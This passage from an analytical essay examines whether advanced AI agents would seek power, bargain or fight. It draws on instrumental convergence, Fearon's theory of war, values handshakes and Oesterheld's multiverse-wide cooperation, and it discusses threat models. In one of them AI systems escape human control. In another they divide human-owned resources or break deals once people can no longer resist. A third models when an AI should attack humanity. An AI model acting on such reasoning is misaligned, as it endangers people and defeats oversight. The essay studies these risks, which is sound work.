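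Gallow shows that rationality alone doesn't make an agent collect resources. His results are less reassuring about the goals that people are likely to give AI systems. The desires he picks at random include desires about how things happen, such as liking Russian roulette, whereas an agent that only wants results more often has a use for money and computers. Comparing plans in pairs can also hide a pattern. In the prize game, each plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, yet most of the plans begin with waiting. Similarly, most of the best plans for achieving something in the world might begin with collecting resources.

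Thorstad objects to counting outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room has two, Dreamland is best for 98% of possible goals. If agents would go there, engineers could easily retire a dangerous one. But a clever agent might see that Dreamland is just another way of being switched off, and then we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of states.

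Thorstad also argues that the shuffled goals may not be goals the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it wasn't mere luck that he grew up without them. Training could likewise make some goals much more probable than others. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking. So the disagreement is largely about how well training works, which a theorem about shuffled goals can't settle.

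### What a larger share is worth

A goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources can fulfil it completely or almost completely. How much an agent wants to expand depends on how much it gains from having more. The table shows what three agents gain by doubling their holdings when there are 1,000 units of resources in total. An agent with linear utility values every unit equally. An agent with logarithmic utility gains one point each time its holdings double. The capped agent has no use for more than 100 units. Each agent's utility is on a different scale, so figures are comparable only within a column.

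| Holdings | Linear | Logarithmic | Capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 20 | +10 | +1 | +10 |
| From 100 to 200 | +100 | +1 | 0 |
| From 500 to 1,000 | +500 | +1 | 0 |

The linear agent values the second half of everything as much as the first. The logarithmic agent values it only as much as going from 10 units to 20, and the capped agent places no value on it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that when total resources grow enormously, a secure share is worth nearly as much as the whole. Suppose two agents each own half of everything, and technology is about to multiply the total by a thousand. If they share the growth equally, a logarithmic agent, which gains one point each time its resources double, gains about 10 points, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If it took everything, it would gain about 11.

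Suppose the agent could fight for the whole, and would have only what it has today if it lost. The next table gives the chance of winning above which fighting would be better than sharing.

| Growth in total resources | Linear agent | Logarithmic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 47% | 77% |
| Thousandfold | 50% | 91% |
| Millionfold | 50% | 95% |

Growth makes the logarithmic agent less willing to fight but hardly affects the linear one. An agent whose half share already exceeds its cap wouldn't fight, however good its odds. If the loser lost everything, the logarithmic agent would need to be even surer of winning before it fought.

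Drexler's argument is strong for agents that benefit less from each extra unit of a resource. Most people are like this about most things, since a tenth house is less useful than a first. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI system's goal could be to make as many copies of something as possible, and the billionth copy could matter as much as the first. An agent like that never has enough, so in a world with limited resources it has reason to take what others have, even though it doesn't care about being ahead of them.

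The argument also depends on the agent's share being secure, because half of a fortune a thousand times larger is worth little if someone else can seize it next year.

### A thousand paperclips beside every atom

An agent that wants a thousand paperclips, which need about a kilogram of steel, has no interest in being powerful. But if it lives next to an agent that wants every atom in existence, whether it can safely ignore its neighbour's strength depends on what restrains the neighbour.

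In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which law and custom protect the less powerful. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people who like to spend their money on making paperclips. They work hard, get rich honestly and eventually become more powerful than all other groups combined. They still respect everyone else's rights, so the others keep secure property that is extremely ample by today's standards, while most of the future's resources become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a very different kind of loss from being killed and robbed. An agent with modest wants would lose nothing by being less powerful than such a community.

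Now suppose that the neighbour obeys no law and leaves others alone only when attacking would cost more than it gained. The paperclip agent has its kilogram of steel and adds D kilograms of defences. To overcome each kilogram of defences, the neighbour must use up a kilograms of its own matter. A successful attack captures both the steel and the defences, so it gains 1 + D and costs aD. The neighbour is therefore better off not attacking if

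aD > 1 + D

which means that D must be more than 1/(a − 1), provided a is greater than 1.

| What the attacker uses up per kilogram of defences | Defences needed |
|---|---|
| 3 kg | more than 0.5 kg |
| 1.5 kg | more than 2 kg |
| 1.1 kg | more than 10 kg |
| 1 kg or less | no amount makes attack unprofitable |

The neighbour's size doesn't appear in the formula. If defence had a three-to-one advantage, even a neighbour that owned a whole planet would lose matter by attacking an agent with slightly more than half a kilogram of defences. So an agent can be safe beside a much stronger one without needing to catch up with it.

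But the advantage of defence depends on both sides' technology. If the neighbour invents better weapons and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.1, the paperclip agent needs twenty times as many defences to keep up, even though it still wants only a thousand paperclips. Once the ratio falls to 1, the neighbour always gains by attacking if it has enough matter to do so, so the paperclip agent can deter it only by having more defences than the neighbour has matter. Even an agent that doesn't care about rank would then have to be the strongest, unless it could hide or make a deal that its neighbour would keep.

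This crude calculation leaves out fear, for example, which could lead the neighbour to attack before the paperclip agent got stronger, even at a loss. It also assumes that the paperclip agent knows what its neighbour wants. Two agents with modest goals could each mistake the other for one that wants every atom and arm themselves in defence, creating a security dilemma. One truly insatiable agent in a large population could make all the others watch its strength closely.

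An agent can also be less contented than it looks. Suppose it gives 99.9% of its concern to having its thousand paperclips and 0.1% to filling the rest of the universe with staples. On a scale from 0 to 1, it values keeping its paperclips and leaving everyone alone at 0.999, seizing everything at 1, and losing its paperclips in a failed attempt at 0. So it will try only if its chance of failure is below 0.1%. While others can resist, it behaves much like a contented agent. Once it is strong enough to be almost certain of success, its small interest in staples will lead it to take over the universe.

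Uncertainty can have a similar effect on an agent that wants only the paperclips. If it is 99.9% sure of keeping them, more guards and spare steel could still raise its chances by up to 0.1 percentage points. The agent might seize power for that gain if conquest were safe, but it wouldn't start a dangerous war. A satiable goal therefore restrains an agent that has something to lose much more than one that nobody can stop. This fits Tarsney's view that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents close to absolute power.

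### What the goals of present systems tell us

Evidence about real AI systems is still thin. Tarsney wrote in 2025 that large language models aren't particularly agentic on their own. Developers make them more so by building them into software that takes a person's instruction, plans how to carry it out and acts on the plan. Many such instructions set satiable goals, meaning ones that can be fully met, such as booking a flight. But a company could easily give its system an insatiable goal, such as making as much money as possible.

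Much then depends on how a system interprets an instruction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this aim. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked about giving everyone tumours, it refused on moral grounds. He argues that systems that understand human morality this well are much less likely to pursue a badly worded goal at all costs.

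His example is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem. But people often do things they know are wrong, so the example is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do during a long task, when a harmful step looked useful and nobody had asked whether it was wrong.

Simpler systems have learned goals that their designers didn't intend. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value collecting keys. When they put it in places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad says that no known example of this kind comes close to the sort of failure that would lead an AI system to disempower humanity, and that many of them involve very simple systems. But the example shows how an agent might fail to learn a satiable goal. Opening chests takes only as many keys as there are chests, while the goal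 of collecting keys has no such limit. Training can apparently produce a goal without a limit even when the designers intended one that has a limit.

Researchers can't yet settle this question by looking inside AI systems, because even current models are hard to interpret. Gallow thinks we need careful empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires at all, and which ones they are likely to have. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their goals are unlikely to resemble a random draw from all possible goals. They might pick up people's concern for fairness and ability to be satisfied. They might also pick up the human wish to come first, which neither Bostrom's argument nor the theorems give us reason to expect.

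## Whether advanced agents would bargain instead of fighting

Even an agent that wants every atom has a reason to avoid war, because fighting destroys some of what it wants. If agents can settle their conflicts by dividing resources, they may be able to coexist with stronger neighbours without having to defeat them.

### Why rational agents fight

Wars are costly but keep happening, which *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) calls the central puzzle about war. Both sides would be better off if they agreed to the eventual settlement without fighting. So to explain a war, we need to know both why a government thought it was worth the cost and why it couldn't get a deal it liked even better.

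Suppose two AI systems want the same 100 units of resources. The first has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and the second has a 40% chance. Fighting would destroy 20 units and leave 80 for the winner. The first system would therefore get 0.6 × 80 = 48 units on average from a fight, and the second would get 0.4 × 80 = 32. Both would do better with any split that gives the first system between 48 and 68 units.

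Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If p is the first side's chance of winning everything, and c₁ and c₂ are what fighting costs each side as a fraction of the total, the range runs from

p − c₁ to p + c₂

In the example, c₁ is 0.12 and c₂ is 0.08. A range always exists as long as fighting is costly, both sides agree on the odds, the resources are divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon compares a leader who does like it to a compulsive gambler, and mentions Hitler as a possible case.

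He finds three ways in which rational sides could still fail to make a deal:

- Private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them.
- Commitment problems. A deal would suit both sides, but at least one of them would have reason to break it later.
- Indivisible goods. The sides can't share the thing they both want.

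### What better reasoning would remove

More intelligent agents might avoid wars that people start out of anger, national pride or wishful thinking. But Fearon's three explanations for war assume that both sides reason perfectly, so greater intelligence can't remove those causes unless it also provides new ways to divide what is in dispute, prove claims or enforce promises. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) likewise warns that capable AI systems might still enter conflicts that leave all of them worse off.

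Ingenuity helps most with indivisible goods, which Fearon finds the least convincing explanation for war. He notes that Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and in principle the two candidates could have taken turns. Two AI systems could similarly draw lots for something they couldn't divide, with the first having a 60% chance of getting it.

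In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a problem of commitment. Suppose two systems draw lots for a prize they can't divide, and the first has a 60% chance of winning the draw and the same chance of winning a fight. If it lost the draw, it could still attack, so its overall chance of getting the prize would be 60% plus 60% of the remaining 40%, or 84%. The second system wouldn't agree to the draw unless something bound the first to accept the result.

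Private information is harder to deal with. If each system thinks it is 70% likely to win, each expects 56 units from a fight, and no split of 100 units can give them both that much. In this example, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 125%. Rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so they could end the disagreement by sharing all their information. But a weak agent gains by seeming strong, and a strong one may need to keep its methods secret. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians badly underestimated the Japanese army, but they had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about it, and Japan might have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

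An agent that can't see what its rival is hiding may rationally risk a war. Suppose the first system doesn't know whether its rival is strong, with a 40% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. It could offer 32 units, which either type would accept, and keep 68. Or it could offer 16, which only a weak rival would accept. It would then keep 84 if the rival is weak, but a strong rival would fight, leaving the first system with an expected 48. The low offer is better on average if the first system is more than about 56% sure that its rival is weak, so it could knowingly accept up to about a 44% risk of war.

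Advanced AI systems might have better ways to prove their strength. One system could promise another a larger share if an inspection confirmed that the other had a hidden advantage. But some advantages, such as a secret way into a rival's computers, lose most of their value once the rival learns about them. Both sides would therefore have to trust the inspector to keep the details secret.

### When promises aren't enough

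Fearon illustrates commitment problems with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

The same thing can happen to the two AI systems if striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose that in a surprise attack, the first system would win 75% of the time and the second 55%. The first then needs 60 units to prefer not attacking and the second needs 44, a total of 104 when only 100 are available. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to a fight that neither started by surprise, but neither could rely on the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war by itself. Even the European governments of July 1914, which believed strongly in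 striking first, had already lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage of surprise narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems worse.

He considers preventive war more important. Suppose the 100 units are a yearly income lasting ten years, and a fight would destroy a fifth of each year's income. The first system is about to finish an upgrade that will raise its chance of winning from 60% to 90%. After that, it will need to leave the second system only 8 units a year, because the second could expect no more from fighting. The table shows what the second system gets over the ten years.

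| What happens | Second system's total |
|---|---|
| It fights before the upgrade | 320 |
| It gets the whole first year's income, then 8 a year | 172 |
| Both keep to a 60–40 split for ten years | 400 |

The second system therefore attacks before the upgrade. A permanent 60–40 split would be better for both, since the first would get 600 instead of the 480 it expects from war. But once the first was stronger, it would have reason to demand more, and it can't credibly promise not to. As Fearon points out, the declining side may fight even if it doesn't fear a future attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

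If the upgrade raised the first system's chance only to 65%, it could keep the peace by giving up the whole first year's income, because the second system would then get 352. Compensation is possible when shifts in power are small or slow, but Powell shows that large, rapid shifts underlie preventive wars, surprise attacks, and wars over things that affect the sides' future strength, such as strategic territory. All three could easily arise among AI systems. If a system can speed up its own research, its strength may change more in a few months than a country's does in decades. Chips would be like strategic territory, because a system that gave some up to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next.

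Powell also describes a case in which peace costs too much. In the ten-year example, fighting destroys 20 units a year. If the two systems must together spend more than 20 a year on weapons to deter each other, and the winner of a war could stop spending, no split would leave both better off than fighting. Peace would be worthwhile again if they could verify that both had disarmed.

### Merging instead of signing a treaty

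LessWrong's *Values handshakes* describes a deal that might solve the commitment problem. In a values handshake, AI systems agree to adopt a common goal that combines their separate goals. The page quotes an example by Scott Alexander, in which humans build an AI system that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks. If both systems know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can both rewrite themselves to make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. In the example with 100 units, the first system would get 12 more units than it expects from a fight, and the second would get 8 more.

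The merged system might also use resources better. Suppose half of the 100 units can each make two paperclips or one thumbtack, and the other half can each make one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If two equally strong systems each take half of both kinds, the first can make 75 paperclips and the second 75 thumbtacks. A merged system could make 100 of each. The two could get the same result by trading, but they would have to agree on terms, and each would still have to guard against the other.

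If a paperclip-making system and a thumbtack-making system agreed to merge, they would need to define the new goal carefully. Suppose the merged system got 0.6 points for each paperclip and 0.4 for each thumbtack. Wherever a unit of resources could make one of either, it would always make a paperclip, so the thumbtack system might have agreed to get nothing. The systems would have to write the intended mix into the goal or use another rule that guaranteed each of them a share.

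Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, argues that mergers like this could make cooperation much cheaper for AI systems than for people. He thinks most of the cost of human cooperation comes from people wanting different things and being unable to enforce agreements. A large company, for example, pays managers to check that employees are working, and loses still more to office politics. People can't rewrite their wishes into an average of everyone's. AI systems might be able to, in a way that the others could check. Or they could build a successor together:

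1. They negotiate its design.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer everything they control to it.
4. They both shut down.

If Dai's proposal worked, it would remove the reason for the preventive war in the ten-year example, because after a merger no separate system would be left to exploit the upgrade. The proposal therefore addresses a problem that better reasoning alone can't solve. But the systems would have to finish the merger before the balance of power shifted, and each would be vulnerable while handing over its resources.

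AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that illustrates some of the practical difficulties of bargaining. Two AI systems, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have escaped effective human control, while a third, Elara-3, serves the United States. They agree to divide space, with 50% for Deep-2 and 25% for each of the others, and design a successor called Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips to do this, and chips that can run nothing else take nearly a year to manufacture. Until those chips are ready, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. The agreement could collapse at any time. A story can't show what real AI systems would do, but this one suggests why even very clever systems might have to give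 up a lot of time and computing power to make a promise reliable.

### Arming before the deal

A values handshake avoids a war, but strength still matters. If each side's share grows with its chance of winning a war, each has a reason to get stronger before the deal.

Suppose both systems have agreed to split the 100 units in proportion to their chances of winning. Before the split, each can spend 5 units to raise its own chance by ten points and lower the other's by ten. The table shows what each has left, with the first system's result first.

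| | Second doesn't arm | Second arms |
|---|---|---|
| First doesn't arm | 60, 40 | 50, 45 |
| First arms | 65, 30 | 55, 35 |

Each system does better by arming, whether or not the other arms, so both do. Their chances remain 60% and 40%, but together they have used up 10 units and have only 90 left. This is a prisoner's dilemma and the kind of wasteful competition that Hirsch described. A second round would use up another 10 units, bringing the total waste to 20, as much as the war would have destroyed.

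The result holds even if the split isn't exactly proportional. Raising a system's chance of winning by ten percentage points adds 8 units to what it can expect from fighting, so even if it gets only the minimum it would accept, it gains more than the 5 units it spends. Systems stop arming when another ten points would take more units than they bring in.

AI systems that never went to war might still race for power, at least until they made a deal. How hard they race depends on how many resources they need to become stronger and on whether something makes extra strength useless.

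The systems might fix their shares before any of them arms. If they can enforce a 60–40 split from the start, extra weapons gain them nothing and they keep all 100 units. Supporters of this idea expect the systems to foresee the arms race, account for it and skip it, just as they would skip the war. That could save the 10 units, but it wouldn't make everyone equally secure. Suppose only the first system is able to arm. It can get 65 by arming before the talks, so it will demand at least 65 now and gain 5 units without building any weapons. Systems that haven't met, or that nobody has built yet, can't make an early deal, so each has reason to arm before it meets the others.

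The two systems could also make a verifiable promise not to arm. In the example, they should be willing to spend up to 10 units on inspection, because the race would use up that much. As with countries, inspection is easier if strength depends on large data centres than if it depends on better algorithms.

They might also follow a norm that ignores strength, such as splitting everything equally or leaving property with whoever already has it. In the original example, the first system would accept an equal share of 50 units, even though it is stronger, because it expects only 48 from a fight. But if its chance of winning rose above 62.5%, it would expect more than 50 from fighting. It might even spend 5 units on weapons to raise its chance to 70%, since a fight would then be worth 56. A norm of equal shares is more secure when a fight would destroy more. If a fight destroyed half of everything,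 the first system could never get more than 50 by fighting, however strong it was. An agent that hopes for cooperation from others it will never meet may have a further reason to follow such a norm.

Human property law is a norm of this kind, and it works mostly because courts and police are stronger than any one citizen. Among agents with no authority above them, such a norm would need support from a balance of power or from the agents' own values.

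### Whether AI systems could trust each other

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, objects that an AI system could fake the source code it offers as proof of its goals. He argues that the more advanced two systems are, the harder it is for either to prove anything to the other. He once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, though he admits this was an overstatement.

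Dai's idea of building a successor partly answers Turchin's objection. The systems don't need to know each other's true goals if both can inspect the new system and watch it being built. Either can refuse a design that serves it badly. But each must also know that the other hasn't kept back weapons or a hidden copy of itself. Shutting down the originals is especially risky, because the first to shut down has to trust the other to follow. The objection is therefore strongest where a system can easily hide or copy its power, and weaker where power depends on factories and data centres, because a large data centre's electricity supply is harder to fake than a file.

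An honest system also takes a risk when it shows its real code. The other side could search the code for weaknesses, or copy and use it. If one system runs a copy of another to see how it behaves, the copy may detect that it is being tested.

Another objection is that advanced AI systems may have no explicit utility function, meaning a formula that assigns a value to every outcome. Today's language models contain no line of code that specifies their goals. If a system has goals at all, they may be spread across billions of numbers in its neural network, so two such systems would have no obvious formulas to average into a compromise.

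They might not need one, because they could train a successor to act as a compromise between them, or keep their own goals and divide resources under a treaty. Dai also expects systems whose goals are easy to separate from the rest of their software to have an advantage, because they can merge and so cooperate better. But a system that trains a successor to follow a compromise faces its own version of human developers' control problem. If it can't reliably control what it builds, handing everything over to a successor is a gamble. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the three systems are fairly sure, but not certain, that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended.

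The blogger titotal expects much more violence, assuming for the sake of argument that advanced AI systems will be single-minded maximisers. He argues that a system that wants only paperclips and one that wants only pencils "cannot 'agree to disagree'" because only one can fill the universe with what it wants. Even two versions of the same system would be enemies if one wanted red paperclips and the other wanted blue. The systems would fight until only one goal was left.

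Opposed goals aren't enough to cause this fight. Each paperclip system would rather fill half the universe for certain than take an even chance of filling 80% of it, so they could divide the universe or agree on a mixture of red and blue paperclips. titotal's argument about timing is harder to answer. As developers release more AI systems, each existing one faces more rivals. In his simplest model, a system's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the effective number of AI competitors. Suppose its chance against humanity is 1% today and doubles every year. If the number of competitors grows by half every year, its chance of final victory rises to about 4% after five years, so it should wait. If the number triples every year, that chance falls to about 0.1%, so it should attack today even though it will almost certainly fail.

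This is a form of preventive war in which the rising power can't promise anything because it may not exist yet. titotal also gives the payoffs for two systems that could each wait or attack. Both get 50 if they wait and 20 if they attack, while one that attacks alone gets 51 and leaves its victim with 10. He correctly treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, but it is one only because a surprise attack is worth one unit more than peace. If an attacker faced even a small penalty, each system would do best to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. So his numbers support the claim that bargains would be fragile better than the claim that every system would fight every other. He also finds his argument somewhat reassuring, because impatient systems would make many failed attacks and give people plenty of warning.

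Agents could limit the damage from failed talks by agreeing in advance to fight a simulated war, or to fight over only a small part of their resources, and to accept the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, is still working in 2026 on what it calls safe Pareto improvements, changes to the way parties bargain that should leave none of them worse off, however the bargaining turns out. But as with drawing lots, the loser of a simulated war may be strong enough to start a real one.

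### People outside the deal

A bargain that is good for AI systems could still be terrible for people. In the late nineteenth century, rival European governments agreed on rules for dividing up Africa at a conference to which they invited no African rulers. A merger could similarly protect AI systems from each other while making them more dangerous to everyone else, since they would no longer be distracted by competing with each other.

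If people had no way to resist, two systems could take everything people owned and divide that 60–40 as well. People would do better if they could destroy something the systems wanted. If people could destroy 10 units before losing, the systems would be better off leaving them anything less than 10 than fighting. But the systems might wait until people could no longer do any damage, and then break the deal. This is the same situation as the ten-year example, with people as the declining side.

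Clifton and colleagues point out that a conflict that harms people may not harm the AI systems fighting it. Suppose the 20 units that a fight destroys are cities and farmland that neither system values. The systems then lose nothing by fighting. On average, a 60% chance of getting everything they care about is worth as much to the first system as a guaranteed 60% share, so the bargaining range shrinks to a single point. The case for expecting peace among AI systems is therefore weakest when most of the damage would fall on others.

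People could instead have an AI system bargain for them. In AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3 bargains for the United States and its allies. They would probably win an all-out war, but Elara-3 accepts only a quarter of space because it wants to avoid death and destruction and would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. A system's concern for human suffering can weaken its bargaining position. In the original example, if the second system counted the human suffering in a war as a loss of 12 units, a fight would be worth only 20 units to it instead of 32, and the first system could demand up to 80 units instead of 68.

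Most people in the story don't know the deal exists. Their governments sign what they think is an arms control treaty, and Chinese leaders, whose own AI system helped negotiate it, later lose power as a result. The deal permanently closes three quarters of space to humanity. People with modest wants might not mind, but anyone who hoped humanity would settle most of the universe would consider this an enormous loss.

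## Whether being strongest on Earth matters in a larger universe

Agents that can meet might avoid a fight by merging their goals in a values handshake. An advanced AI system might also consider agents it will never meet. If the universe is large enough, some of them are probably far stronger than anything on Earth, so a system that dominated this planet still wouldn't be the strongest.

The existence of more powerful agents elsewhere matters, by itself, only to an agent that wants to outrank everyone. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can make just as many from the Earth's iron whether or not someone more powerful lives a trillion light years away. An argument for that agent to give up on dominance would have to connect what it does here with what distant agents do. Bostrom and the researcher Caspar Oesterheld have each proposed such a connection.

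### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft manuscript, argues roughly as follows:

1. There is probably a cosmic host, meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale.
2. The host may care about places it doesn't directly control, and may be able to influence them indirectly.
3. The host may have norms, as human societies do.
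4. We would have reason to respect those norms, and so would any superintelligence we built.
5. We therefore have reason to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", meaning one that cooperates and doesn't insist on getting its own way.

Premise 1 could be true even if there are no aliens nearby. Bostrom thinks the observable universe is arguably unlikely to contain any, but the whole universe may be infinite, and some physical theories imply that there are many other universes. We might also be living in a computer simulation, whose makers would have enormous power over us. Bostrom counts gods as possible hosts too.

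Premise 2 is harder to defend for a host that can't reach us. Suppose a superintelligence on Earth wants paperclips everywhere. A distant civilisation that can predict how such systems behave could decide to make paperclips in its own region if, and only if, it expects those systems to show restraint. The superintelligence would then have a reason to show restraint, even though nobody could punish it. This works only if the superintelligence cares about distant regions and expects someone there to predict it accurately.

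On premise 3, Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisations might come to share values because they develop in similar ways, or might coordinate by predicting each other's choices, though he allows that they might be in conflict. For premise 4, he gives moral and self-interested reasons. A strong passenger in a sleeping compartment, for example, may have a moral reason not to force the window shut if everyone else wants it open. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might not have moral motives, which would leave it with only the self-interested reasons.

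The strength of those reasons depends on the agent's goal. The agent discussed earlier, with a thousand paperclips and a 0.1% interest in staples, would take over once nobody on Earth could stop it. But it would hold back if it thought a host was more than 0.1% likely to respond by destroying everything it had. An agent that valued every atom equally and already had 1% of those within reach would hold back only if it thought this response was more than 99% likely.

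These figures are based on the assumption that the host would punish a takeover but not restraint. If the agent thought the host equally likely to punish either, the threats would give it no reason to hold back. Bostrom admits that we often don't know what the norms require, though he expects a superintelligence to be better at working this out. But a superintelligence might also discover that it had nothing to fear, and Bostrom notes that some self-interested reasons to follow norms depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may no longer have.

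The norms might even give an agent a new reason to get stronger. Bostrom's list of ways a host could share out influence includes one vote per civilisation, but also one vote per joule of energy and more votes for more powerful civilisations. He also thinks the host would probably dislike delays that made it much more likely that nobody here would ever build superintelligence, so respect for the host wouldn't always favour holding back. This isn't an argument for racing, because he is much less worried about short pauses, such as a leading developer stopping for six months to check its safety measures.

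### Playing against a copy

Oesterheld's argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play once, without communicating, and it doesn't depend on a host or on punishment. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

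Defecting gains the agent one point whatever the other player does. Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, facing the same situation. If both reason the same way, they will make the same choice, so either both get 2 points or both get 1.

Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. According to causal decision theory, it should choose the action that causes the best outcome. Its choice has no effect on its copy, so it should defect. According to evidential decision theory, it should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would know that its copy had too, so it should cooperate.

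The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r on average and defecting is worth 3 − 2r. An agent that follows evidential decision theory therefore cooperates if r is above 75%.

The more players there are, the weaker the connection between their choices needs to be for cooperation to be worthwhile. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a game in which each of 20 people either takes $5 or gives $2 to every other player. Everyone gets $38 if all of them give and $5 if all of them take. On the evidential view, it is worth giving up the $5 if your giving makes it more likely, by more than about 13 percentage points, that each of the other 19 players gives too. With a billion other players, an increase of a millionth of a percentage point would be more than enough.

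### Cooperating with strangers

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this reasoning to the universe as a whole. His argument has four main premises:

1. The universe contains a vast number of agents, some of whom think about choices like this one in much the same way as we do.
2. Some of those agents have different values from ours.
3. If our decision to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too, that is a reason to cooperate.
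4. We and they care about what happens in each other's regions, and can sometimes help each other's values at little cost.

Suppose an agent wants only to reduce suffering, and little suffering is left in its region. It could do one more unit of good by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents that value art and science. Elsewhere, an agent that values art may already have plenty of it and be able to relieve suffering easily. If the two reason alike, the first agent's choice to promote the second's values is evidence that the second will promote its values in return.

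In Oesterheld's simplest calculation, all the agents' decisions match perfectly. Each can produce b units of value for itself, or B units for each of k agents picked at random. If all of them help others, each can expect to receive kB, so helping is better when kB is greater than b. He concludes that all the cooperators should act on the same compromise, a weighted sum of everyone's values in which an agent's own values get no special priority.

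This would change how an AI system saw a rival on Earth. Suppose the rival doesn't accept the argument, but its values are as common as the system's own among distant cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the system would then add the rival's payoff to its own. It would value mutual cooperation at 4, mutual defection at 2, and either side exploiting the other at 3. It would cooperate whatever the rival did, and wouldn't mind which of them got the higher payoff. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, its enmity would be zero.

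### Whether similarity is a reason to cooperate

Causal decision theorists reject premise 3. They say that if other agents are going to cooperate anyway, we would do even better by defecting. A familiar argument against relying on correlations uses an invented example in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. The difference is due to a gene that causes both abscesses and a liking for gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing therefore protects people, even though it is evidence that they have the gene.

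Oesterheld replies that the connection between two copies is different because it comes from their shared reasoning, not from a gene that influences them both. He also argues that evidential decision theory may recommend chewing. Someone who decides after studying the figures isn't acting on the liking for chewing that the gene produces, so their decision may be only weak evidence of whether they have the gene. Both replies are reasonable, but no experiment can settle the matter. If an agent cooperates with its copy and gets 2, a causal decision theorist can still say that it would have got 3 by defecting.

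Many philosophers side with causal decision theory. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, since their contents are already fixed. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of philosophers would take both and 20% only the closed one. He finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger than the case for it, but says specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

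Even an AI system that followed causal decision theory could have reason to cooperate with its future copies. If it expected someone to copy it tomorrow, it could commit today to cooperating, which would cause its copies to cooperate too. But this commitment couldn't influence agents who already exist in distant regions.

### How much there is to gain

Premises 1 and 2 are in tension, because the agents most likely to reason as we do may also share our values, in which case there is nothing to trade. Oesterheld thinks this worry is exaggerated, because agents with almost any values could use the same decision theory.

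Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that the gain from compromise depends heavily on how many other agents each agent thinks have a different goal. Suppose there are two goals, and the value of spending on either grows with the square root of the amount spent. If every agent thinks that half of the others have the other goal, the best compromise makes everyone about 41% better off. If each thinks that only a quarter do, the gain is about 5%, and at a tenth it is 0.6%. The gain falls more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

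If returns don't diminish at all, there may be no gain from cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel in a separate universe. Every ton one uses for the other's goal is a ton lost to their own, so they have no reason to cooperate. He expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others. But the insatiable agents that people worry about most would often be closest to this case.

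Nobody knows what distant agents value. Oesterheld suggests guessing from how evolution shapes moral attitudes and leaving the details to future AI systems. He adds that we don't know how common our own values are, so we can't assume they deserve the most weight. That is a good reason not to ignore other values, but an agent still has to work out which ones to serve. The cooperators also have to settle on the same compromise without communicating. Treutlein shows that some groups could do better by leaving a compromise that includes everyone and forming a smaller one among themselves.

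### What an agent would still need power for

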